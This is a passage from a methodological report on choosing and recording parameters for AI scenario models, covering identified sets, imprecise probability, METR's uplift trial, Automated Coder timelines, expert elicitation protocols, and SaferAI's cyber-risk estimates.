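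The combinations that remain form the identified set. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) explains that they all have the same likelihood, so the data fit them equally well. Bayesian estimates combine the data with a prior distribution chosen beforehand. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) summarizes a 2015 result by Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton: even an infinite sample only confines the answer to the identified set, and inside the set the final distribution is proportional to the prior.

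Suppose, for example, that a perfect survey found that people do exactly 1.4 percent of all tasks with AI, which is the economic model's figure for mid-2026. That figure is the product of m, the share of tasks AI affects, and d, the diffusion across them. If d is at most 0.32 and m at most 0.624, then m could be anything from 0.044 to 0.624. A uniform distribution over that range gives an 83 percent chance that m exceeds the model's value of 0.14, and a log-uniform one gives 56 percent. Surveying more workers would not change either percentage, because the survey measures only the product of m and d.

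Modellers can also adopt a prior without noticing. The standard algorithm for sign restrictions draws combinations of causes at random, and *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* argues that this builds in an arbitrary, unacknowledged prior. The paper therefore avoids sign restrictions in its study of government spending. Baumeister and Hamilton advise choosing the prior openly and defending it with knowledge of the subject. In a scenario model, this means recording the shape of a distribution as a separate assumption in the register.

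*Beyond Validity* (2026) points out that false sign restrictions may still leave a set of possible answers, and that this set may exclude the truth. Finding values that satisfy every inequality therefore doesn't prove that the inequalities are right. Different causes can also satisfy the same signs, as *Structural Analysis of Vector Autoregressive Models* (2023) mentions. For example, AI progress could speed up because of help from AI, more computing power or more staff, and the direction of the change doesn't distinguish between them.

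### Imprecise probability

A modeller who wants probabilities without committing to one prior can keep several distributions and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give. In the example above, the chance that m exceeds 0.14 would be 56 to 83 percent. This approach is called imprecise probability, and the statistician Peter Walley set out its theory in a 1991 book.

Its supporters argue that a single number hides the difference between knowledge and ignorance. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50 percent, but only the first has evidence for it. An interval shows this difference and lets a modeller include the judgements they hold, such as "at least as likely above 0.14 as below", without inventing the rest of the distribution.

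Critics reply that someone still has to decide which distributions belong in the set. If every distribution on the range is allowed, the chance that m exceeds 0.14 can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and narrowing it takes the same kind of judgement as choosing one distribution. Evidence can't narrow very wide sets, because they include distributions so concentrated on one value that no evidence would shift them. Intervals may also leave a decision open. A ministry that would act on a probability above 70 percent can't tell from an interval of 56 to 83 percent whether to act, and a rule such as preparing for the worst case in effect picks one distribution.

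The last objection is weaker than it looks for a scenario model, because if two defensible distributions lead to opposite decisions, the ministry should know that before it acts. The objection about very wide sets is stronger. It is a reason to use a few named distributions, each with a stated justification, instead of every distribution the evidence permits, and running a model with three or four distributions takes little effort.

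### The search discount for displaced workers

The evidence supports little more than a direction for the search discount, μ, in the model of Korinek and colleagues. An unemployed worker from a cognitive occupation searches at full strength for another cognitive job and at a fraction μ of full strength for any other job, so a lower μ makes switching out of cognitive work harder. If cognitive occupations stop hiring and the openings per searcher elsewhere stay the same, halving μ doubles the expected search time.

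The data determine μ well for normal times. In 2010–19, 19 percent of job-finders from cognitive occupations took a job outside them, and 11 percent of job-finders from other occupations took a cognitive one. The odds of crossing were therefore 19/81, or 0.23, for the first group and 11/89, or 0.12, for the second. In the model, the first group's odds equal μ times the hiring rate of the other occupations relative to the cognitive ones, and the second group's odds equal μ divided by that relative rate. Multiplying the two odds cancels the relative rate and leaves μ², so μ is √(0.23 × 0.12), or 0.17.

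Korinek and colleagues give two reasons to expect a lower value for workers displaced by AI: the value fitted to managers and professionals is 0.09, and crowding occurs when many people search at once.

Both reasons for setting μ below 0.17 have weaknesses. The first applies only if AI displaces mainly managers and professionals. Sales and office workers crossed 28 percent of the time, which would put their μ at roughly 0.3 if hiring rates were the same. Lowering μ for the second reason may count the same crowding twice, because the model's hiring equation already lowers each person's chances when more people compete for the same openings, and its posting speed already delays the new jobs. A value below 0.17 is still reasonable, but less certain than two separate reasons make it seem.

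The extreme scenario's value of 0.04 has no source and is half of the substantial scenario's 0.08. Anyone who attaches probabilities to the model has to decide how likely values below 0.04 are, and the answer depends almost entirely on the encoding.

| Encoding of μ < 0.17 | Chance that μ is below 0.04 | Median μ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 0.17 | 24% | 0.085 |
| Log-uniform from 0.04 to 0.17 | 0% | 0.082 |
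| Log-uniform from 0.01 to 0.17 | 49% | 0.041 |
| Lower half of a lognormal centred on 0.17, with k = 4 | 9% | 0.096 |
| Uniform search time from 3 to 51 months | 80% | 0.019 |

Korinek and colleagues chose none of these encodings. All five satisfy the inequality, and none would stand out in a list of parameters. The log-uniform distribution starting at 0.04 gives a chance of zero because it treats the extreme scenario's value as a lower bound, though nobody has argued that μ can't be lower. Lowering that bound to 0.01 raises the chance to about half.

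The distribution over search times uses a formula from the same paper to convert months to μ, μ = 0.17 × 3 / months, where three months is a typical search in normal times. It is uniform over months and covers values of μ from 0.01 to 0.17. Because long searches correspond to low values of μ, it puts 80 percent of the probability below 0.04, even though it looks as neutral as a uniform distribution over μ.

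Korinek and colleagues designed the conversion for a survey in which US adults estimated how long a worker displaced by AI in 2030 would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median answer, about eight months, gives a μ of 0.064, and the middle half of the answers give values from 0.025 to 0.111. Between a quarter and a half of respondents gave answers that imply a μ below 0.04. These answers are public opinion about 2030, and the conversion attributes the whole delay to μ, including any part caused by a shortage of openings. The survey is still a reason not to treat 0.04 as the lowest possible value.

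The best use of this evidence is to run the model with μ at 0.17, 0.09, 0.04 and perhaps 0.02, without assigning probabilities to these values, and once at 0.3 in case AI displaces mostly office staff. The paper's robustness tables vary the supply of capital and the rigidity of wages but not μ, so they don't show how much of the extreme scenario's 17.9 percent unemployment among cognitive workers depends on setting μ to 0.04.

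### A floor for uplift from METR's trial

The evidence on uplift includes a randomised trial, but its result is useful mainly as a lower bound. METR had found in its first trial, in early 2025, that AI made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted over 800 tasks from their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

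With AI, the original developers took 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less. Dividing 1 by the fraction of time still needed gives uplifts of 1.22 (1/0.82) and 1.04 (1/0.96). The confidence intervals were wide, from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the original group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new one. As uplifts, these are 0.92 to 1.61 and 0.92 to 1.18, so neither rules out a slowdown.

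METR thinks that selection made these estimates too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took. METR concludes that the estimate is probably a lower bound, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement since early 2025.

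Partial identification can show how much the missing tasks might matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the tasks the new developers held back would have taken a fifth of their working time without AI. On the rest, AI reduced the time by 4 percent. If AI helps at least as much on the missing tasks, total time with AI is at most 0.96 of the time without it. If AI does the missing tasks instantly, total time falls to 0.8 × 0.96, or 0.77. Uplift is therefore between 1.04 and 1.30, before allowing for sampling error or for the developers who refused to take part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, used deliberately high values for both the missing tasks and the missing developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent.

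Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project treats 1.04 as "something like a lower bound" on uplift for software engineers at the leading AI companies in August 2026. The trial's selection effects support this reading, though that depends on an assumption about who was missing from the trial. The difference in setting also supports it, because those engineers have newer AI and probably use it more than the trial's volunteers did. Sampling error is the main reason for doubt, since the trial's intervals extend below 1. METR's Thomas Kwa calculated a much higher floor from Anthropic's code output. Every production model he tried puts uplift for researchers above 2, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

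### From the floor to a date

In August, Lifland and colleagues published a simple model that needs only three parameters to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo's median values were 2 for today's coding uplift, 5 months for the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles, and 20 for the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. The 5 months is longer than staff surveys implied, partly because he deferred to other researchers who think uplift doubles more slowly. The 20 is a little below the 32 in the full AI Futures Model's median case, because the full model doesn't account for AI completing coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

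If u is today's uplift, uplift minus 1 has to grow from u − 1 to 19. The number of months is

5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

For an uplift of 2, this is 5 × log₂ 19, or 5 × 4.25, which is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028.

| Starting uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | New developers in METR's trial | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
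| 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour | 4.8 | 24 | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The trial gives only a minimum for uplift, so it can set a latest date for the Automated Coder but not an earliest one. If uplift is at least 1.04 and the other two parameters are right, the Automated Coder arrives no later than spring 2030. Kokotajlo's choice of 2, which lies between Greenblatt's estimate and the staff survey, is a judgement that is consistent with the minimum but not derived from it.

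The date is sensitive to small changes in the floor, because the formula subtracts 1. At 1.02 the date would be five months later than at 1.04, and at 1.00 it would never come. The trial could not reliably distinguish between these values. An error of 0.02 in a starting uplift of 4, by contrast, would move the date by only about a day and a half. The other parameters matter less than the choice of starting uplift. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds three and a half months, and shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 moves Kokotajlo's date to November 2027.

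Suppose a modeller decides that uplift lies between 1.04 and 4. A uniform distribution over that range has a median of 2.52, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in February 2028. If uplift minus 1 is log-uniform instead, the median uplift is 1.35 and the arrival date is January 2029. The chance of arrival after the end of 2028 is 11 percent with the first distribution and 51 percent with the second. The formula for the date contains the logarithm of u − 1, where u is uplift, so the second distribution spreads the probability evenly over dates from September 2027 to spring 2030. Most readers would consider that a neutral way to express ignorance about the date, and many would say the same of a uniform distribution over uplift.

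New evidence made the low end of this range implausible for the leading companies. In November, Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment of Anthropic to imply that AI alone had multiplied the pace of overall progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that multiplier by November. Because computing power also limits overall progress, the uplift to people's work must be higher than 1.7. Outsiders can't easily examine the evidence for the 1.7 estimate, and METR writes that much of the redacted part had several plausible interpretations. The evidence is still enough to replace 1.04 as a working floor for Anthropic.

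The episode also shows that when a quantity is rising, a floor stays true but becomes less useful, while a ceiling eventually becomes false. The sunset date in the register therefore matters more for ceilings, such as the 32 percent limit on diffusion.

### When to keep a range, pick a number or drop the parameter

A modeller should keep the range when different values inside it would change the answer to the question the model is for. If the output only rises or only falls as the parameter increases, running the model at both ends is enough. Otherwise the modeller should also run it at points in between. If the range has an open end, as uplift does, the modeller should report a one-sided result, such as a latest date, and label any value picked from inside the range as a choice. The modeller should add a distribution only when somebody needs a probability, and should then run at least two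 shapes that respect the evidence and treat any probability that changes greatly between them as unknown.

A single value for a parameter is enough when the result hardly changes across the range. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 3 but also ran their model at 1, at 6 and with unlimited supply. In the substantial scenario, labour's share of income in 2030 is between 55 and 57 percent whichever value they use, so someone interested only in that share can use 3. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ranges from 9 percent below its path without AI to 30 percent above it. A modeller studying wages in that scenario must keep the range, even though the parameter and the evidence for it are the same.

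A single number is also right when it defines the scenario. "Suppose AI creates no new tasks for people" is a premise, and a distribution around zero would obscure it. When a source gives only a scale and the model needs one value from that range, the geometric mean of the two ends, √(low × high), is a sensible default. When a source gives only a direction, the reference value is often the best choice for a baseline run because it is the only number in the source. Further runs should use values on the side where the truth probably lies. The register should class any other number as judgement and include the name of the person who chose it.

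Sometimes the modeller can remove a poorly supported parameter by rewriting the model, for example by replacing affected tasks and diffusion with their product. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it began to extrapolate uplift alongside time horizons. With uplift, its modellers no longer had to guess which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and it mattered less how far the trend would accelerate.

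METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main criticism of the larger model concerns the parameter that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and the paper suggests that the time horizon may be too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

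Deleting a parameter doesn't remove the assumption, because the remaining equations still imply a value for it. A model that extrapolates time horizons without the acceleration parameter implies a constant doubling time. If Korinek and colleagues deleted the search discount, they would in effect set μ to 1, and a laid-off software engineer could look for work as an electrician as easily as an unemployed electrician could. Before dropping a parameter, the modeller should work out the implied value and check it against the same inequality or range. A μ of 1 fails that check because it is about six times the value measured in normal times, and the evidence points to a value lower than the measured one.

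## Eliciting and recording expert judgement

When a model needs a parameter that no data can determine, someone has to judge its value. A modeller who does this alone gives readers one number and one person's reasons. Elicitation means asking several experts the same carefully worded question, requesting ranges, and recording each answer and the reasoning behind it. The main protocols differ mostly in how they handle disagreement between experts.

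### IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Each expert first studies the evidence alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second set of numbers, and the analyst combines these sets mathematically.

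Experts state different levels of confidence, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to the same level. A common method is to scale each range in proportion to the confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 percent, and the expert is 60 percent confident that the true value lies between 25 and 45 percent. To get a 90 percent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 22.5 to 52.5 percent. This is only a convention, and it can produce impossible values, such as a share above 100 percent. Fitting a distribution with the right limits avoids that.

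Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a group of experts agrees on one distribution. The experts privately write down plausible limits, a median and quartiles for the quantity being estimated. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows the curves to the group. After discussion, the group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing all the arguments. The facilitator fits a distribution to that and tells the group what it implies, such as the value that the quantity has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The group adjusts the distribution until everyone accepts its implications.

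Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Along with the real questions, they answer about ten or more "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert's percentiles are right, 90 percent of the true answers should fall between the 5th and the 95th, half of them on each side of the median. A statistical accuracy score gives the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance. With ten seed questions and errors balanced on both sides, an expert whose ranges miss none of the true answers scores 0.55, one who misses four scores 0.10, and one who misses six scores 0.002. The analyst multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges and weights the experts by the product, giving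 no weight to those below a cut-off. Because the accuracy scores differ so much, one or two experts often determine most of the result.

SHELF produces a single distribution, which is convenient for a scenario model of AI but can hide disagreement that readers need to know about. Cooke's model needs seed questions that resemble the real ones. An analyst could ask about last year's benchmark results or adoption surveys, but someone who knows those well may be no better at judging the damage from an AI that doesn't exist yet. IDEA takes the least preparation and keeps the experts' disagreement visible.

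### Overconfidence and weighting by performance

Experts usually give ranges that are too narrow. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested IDEA's four-number question on epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists in 2010. Ranges standardised to 80 percent confidence contained the true value 68 percent of the time. This was better than earlier studies had found, and the four-number format seemed to work better than asking directly for an 80 percent range. A modeller who uses such ranges unchanged will still get a distribution that is too narrow.

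The evidence on performance weighting is favourable but disputed. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that Cooke's supporters had mostly tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke later set the weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. This answers Clemen's main objection, but seed questions are more like one another than like a forecast about 2030.

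The Forecasting Research Institute's recent *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. The median forecast for performance with the models was 27 percent, and the actual figure was 5 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. One trial can't establish a general rule, but this result is a reason to include good forecasters on a panel and not to weight its members by subject knowledge alone.

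### The Cybench pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried IDEA on AI risk in a two-hour online workshop. They chose one step of a cyberattack and assumed that criminals complete it 25 percent of the time without AI. They then showed cybersecurity experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a benchmark of security exercises. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of completing the step with help from an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

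The experts put the chance at 30 to 35 percent with the AI of early 2025, and at 40 to 65 percent with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. On the fourth task, the final answers were 55, 60 and 60 percent in one group, and 33 and 33 percent in the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI this capable would help them a great deal. The second thought solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence about messy real operations.

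Before the discussion, answers ranged from 40 to 60 percent in the first group and were 32 and 35 percent in the second. The discussion brought people closer to others in their group, but the two groups still disagreed. The five final answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five, and a confidence interval that treats them as five independent ones will be too narrow.

The workshop also revealed problems with the question. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two experts who had misread it, and others weren't sure whether it meant that the AI could solve the task once or every time. Some participants felt drawn to raise their answer with each task because the tasks were in order of difficulty. A trial run with two or three people would catch many ambiguities, and giving some experts the tasks in a different order would show how much the order matters.

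### SaferAI's larger study

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended this work to nine complete attack scenarios. The study is the fullest use of elicitation in a scenario model of AI so far. Each factor in a scenario, such as the number of attackers or the damage from a successful attack, depends on the hardest task that the attackers' AI can complete on Cybench or a second benchmark, BountyBench.

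The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, which still required estimates of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each of these 50 estimates consisted of four numbers, so every expert had to supply 200 numbers in each of two rounds. Superforecasters led a discussion between the rounds. To limit the work, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time without AI.

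Murray and colleagues treat each best guess as the most likely value and fit a distribution around it. Probabilities get a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Quantities without a natural maximum get a PERT distribution, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert's answers lead to values of 1, 2 and 15, the mean is 4, twice the best guess. Raising only the upper limit to 27 raises the mean to 6. If four independent factors all changed this way, expected damage would rise fivefold although nobody had changed a best guess. The result can therefore depend heavily on the upper limits, which are the hardest numbers to judge.

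The simulation picks an expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies them, and repeats. This keeps each expert's views together. Someone who expects AI to help attackers a lot in one respect will often expect the same in others, so drawing each factor from a different expert would partly cancel out the differences between experts and make the total look more certain.

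In seven of the nine scenarios, expected yearly damage was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI, and higher still with an AI that could complete every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable.

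The team also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew they were outliers. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This tests consistency rather than accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

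Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and it leaves out most of what defenders might do in response. It may also miss rare, extreme losses, because the experts were judging uncertainty about average harm. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team calls relying on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation" and reports that some experts thought the task they were shown had little to do with the step they had to judge.

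### Language models as estimators

For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model answered as five invented experts with different backgrounds, and did so in a single round because a second had not improved the estimates. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, which human experts had also judged, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because the model of risk multiplies its factors together, two factors that are each 70 percent lower reduce the total by a factor of about eleven. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the language model's. The invented experts also agreed with one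 another more than the real ones did, perhaps because they were all the same language model.

The language model sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less, even though it was told that this AI could also do all the easier tasks. In two scenarios, expected damage was lower with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. The rationale the language model generated was that immature tools would hinder the attackers, but part of the fall probably comes from the shape of its ranges. The figures without AI had long upper tails, and the language model often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ranges. In the PERT example, lowering the upper limit from 15 to 3 halves the mean even though the best guess stays the same. The problem is worse in some scenarios than in others, so it also affects comparisons between scenarios, for which Murray and colleagues consider their results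 useful.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark, showed a panel of five simulated experts the other agents' scores, and asked for the missing one. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean. However, the panels' plausible ranges were too narrow, as people's are, and contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

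When Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. The panels were relying on what they knew about particular AI models. They have no such knowledge of a hypothetical future AI, so accuracy on this test may not carry over to the estimates a scenario model needs.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's two studies with panels simulated by language models. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities and differed most on open-ended counts. The reasons the panels gave helped Lorenz and Fritz trace one persistent gap between human and simulated estimates in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question. After they clarified the wording, the estimates became consistent.

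They could do this only because SaferAI had published individual answers and reasons, which few studies do. A register entry for an elicited parameter should include the exact question, the evidence the experts saw, each person's first and second answers with their reasons, and the rule that turned the answers into a distribution. If the estimator was a language model, the entry should also include the model version and full prompt.

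### From survey answers to parameters

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed the public, asking 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, whether it will work alone, how much time it saves, and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. The researchers then used a fixed rule to convert each answer into a parameter.

For the capability question, respondents saw eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI would do each one as well as a skilled professional. The rule for the share of all tasks that AI affects in 2030 is

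m = (tasks expected by 2030 / 8) × 0.95 × 0.62

The 0.95 allows for knowledge work that will still need a person present, and 0.62 is the cognitive share of all work. The median respondent expected six of the eight tasks, which gives 0.95 × 0.62 × 6/8 ≈ 0.44, between the substantial scenario's 0.30 and the extreme scenario's 0.50.

The rule treats each task as an equal share of knowledge work, so a Nobel-level discovery adds as much to m as monthly bookkeeping, about 7 percentage points. The result also depends on which tasks are listed. If two more office tasks replaced the two hardest ones, someone with the same beliefs about AI might tick all eight and get an m of 0.59.

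The survey contains a check on this rule. Employed respondents estimated what share of their working hours goes to tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 percent, whereas the task list implies 71 percent. Using 27 percent would make m about 0.17, lower than in the modest scenario. With the survey's median answers for use and time savings, the multiplication from the start of the report then gives a productivity gain of 1.8 percent, compared with 4.6 percent from the task list. People know their own jobs well but may overrate how hard those jobs are to automate, so a modeller should run both values.

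The rule for time savings makes a different assumption, that AI will save no more time per task in 2030 than people think it does now. Respondents estimate how long a suitable task takes with today's AI, but the rule uses their answers to set the gain per use in 2030.

The modellers ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, which keeps each person's beliefs together, as SaferAI's simulation does. The median result was a GDP 8.6 percent above its path without AI, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent. The two figures are close partly because every run took its remaining parameters, such as the number of new human tasks, from the substantial scenario. The five questions don't cover the growth or unemployment people expect, so nobody knows whether respondents would accept the economy their answers imply.

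### Judging parts and judging wholes

An expert can judge the parts of a model or its final result. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter guesses that asking experts directly about the outcome works better than modelling. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses direct questions. The median estimate from 46 specialists was a 0.3 percent yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, and 1.5 percent if language models gained several specified capabilities. A direct question lets experts draw on everything they know, including causes that a model would omit. But if two experts give different answers, readers can't tell from the numbers alone what they disagree about.

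In one case, the same people forecast both some of a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model, estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need, then projects when developers will have it. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) replaced some of the model's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, then compared the results with these groups' direct forecasts of transformative AI. "Transformative" meant that world GDP in some year would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent.

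| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with Epoch AI's inputs | 76% | 76% |
| Model with the group's own inputs where available | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer | 3.75% | 16% |

(A caveat in the post gives 35 and 46 percent for the middle row, which contradicts its own tables, but the gap is large either way.)

Using the superforecasters' inputs in the model reduces the odds by a factor of 2.8, but their direct answer is lower by a further factor of 29. Most of their disagreement with the model must therefore concern something other than those inputs. The tournament had no question about how much computing power transformative AI would need, so that input stayed at Epoch AI's value. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar think the forecasters would have rejected the model's assumptions. Some of the gap concerns economics. Superforecasters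 gave a 13 percent chance to AI that could fully replace human labour, or transform the world as profoundly, by 2070, and many of them evidently thought this could happen without growth of 15 percent.

The direct answers also had problems. Superforecasters gave a 3.75 percent chance of such growth by 2070 but only 3 percent by 2100, although the chance by the later date cannot be lower. When an estimate built from parts conflicts with a direct estimate, either could be wrong. It helps to show the experts both numbers and ask which they would change. If they keep both, they are rejecting a structural assumption, and the modeller can ask which one.

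The 2070 question is still open, but the forecasters' inputs now look too low. Superforecasters expected the largest training run in 2024 to cost $35 million, and GPT-4 had probably cost more than that before the tournament closed in October 2022. That input hardly affects the model's output. Their forecast for growth in spending has a much larger effect, and they expected only 6 to 11 percent a year, far below the historical trend of 34 to 91 percent that Epoch AI used. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that leading forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, citing a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Higher inputs would move the model's output back towards 76 percent and widen the gap. This record of underestimation is weaker evidence against the direct answers, which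 also depend on economic growth.

### Adjusting the result after the model has run

Modellers sometimes don't believe their own model's output. They can publish an overall adjustment, as one AI Futures Model author did in December 2025 by moving the model's median date about 18 months later. They can also attach a warning, as Epoch AI did when it said that the Direct Approach's outputs were not its authors' overall views.

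There is a reason to adjust a model's result by judgement: every model leaves things out, and its author often knows in which direction an omission pushes the result. For example, publishing a date that ignores a likely shortage of training data would mislead anyone who took it for a forecast. But an adjustment can restore the opinion the author held before building the model. It can also count evidence twice, if the author has already lowered a parameter for the same reason. And if the final number mixes calculation and intuition and turns out to be wrong, readers can't tell which of the two caused the error.

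In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, staff improved the accuracy of a computer's forecasts on average by adjusting them. Large adjustments helped most, small ones often did harm, and upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones. Adjustments to AI models are probably less reliable, because modellers may wait years to find out whether they were right, while sales planners find out soon. The finding about small adjustments still suggests adjusting a model only when there is a specific reason to make a large change.

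A modeller can test an adjustment to a model's output by finding the parameter change that would produce it. With Kokotajlo's values, the simple uplift model in the previous section puts the Automated Coder 21 months away. Adding 18 months by changing only the doubling time of uplift minus 1 would require raising that doubling time from 5 months to about 9. A modeller who finds 9 months implausible needs another reason for the delay. It also helps to write down a direct estimate before running the model, and to publish the raw output, the adjusted figure and the reason for the difference.

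### How well AI forecasters do at such questions

An AI forecaster could give an outside opinion on the inputs or the final result. According to Alexander, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised ones.

Scenario models mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as how many workers will lose their jobs if AI affects 30 percent of tasks. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The specialists Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters.

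Many of the questions behind a model are also causal, which makes them even harder to answer. A forecaster who hears that AI will affect 30 percent of tasks by 2030 may infer that investment is booming, and predict low unemployment for that reason. But the modeller wants to know how AI affects unemployment when everything else stays the same. Researchers can't rerun a real economy to check such answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

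## Combining sources that disagree about a parameter

Members of an expert panel all estimate the same thing, but published sources often estimate different things. When two sources give different values for a parameter, the modeller should first convert both values to the same quantity, population and date, because doing so may remove the difference.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's capabilities and risks, that AI was still "well short" of doubling the pace of the company's progress. Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift at the company is 2.5. A researcher's output and a company's progress are different quantities, and Greenblatt's formula connects them:

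R&D speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (compute speed-up)^0.45

If the supply of computing power doesn't change, the last factor is 1, and a labour speed-up of 2.5 makes R&D 1.66 times as fast. Doubling the pace of R&D would take a labour speed-up of about 3.5. Both statements can therefore be true, and their average would describe neither the researchers nor the company.

### Pooling rules

Some gaps remain after the conversion. Anthropic's staff surveys imply that uplift minus 1 doubles every 2 months, while METR's survey of technical workers implies about 7 months. Suppose a modeller needs this doubling time for a leading AI company and treats both figures as imperfect measurements of it. The modeller gives each survey a lognormal distribution centred on its figure, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the natural logarithm.

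Linear pooling averages the two probability densities, using weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x)

Logarithmic pooling multiplies them and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂

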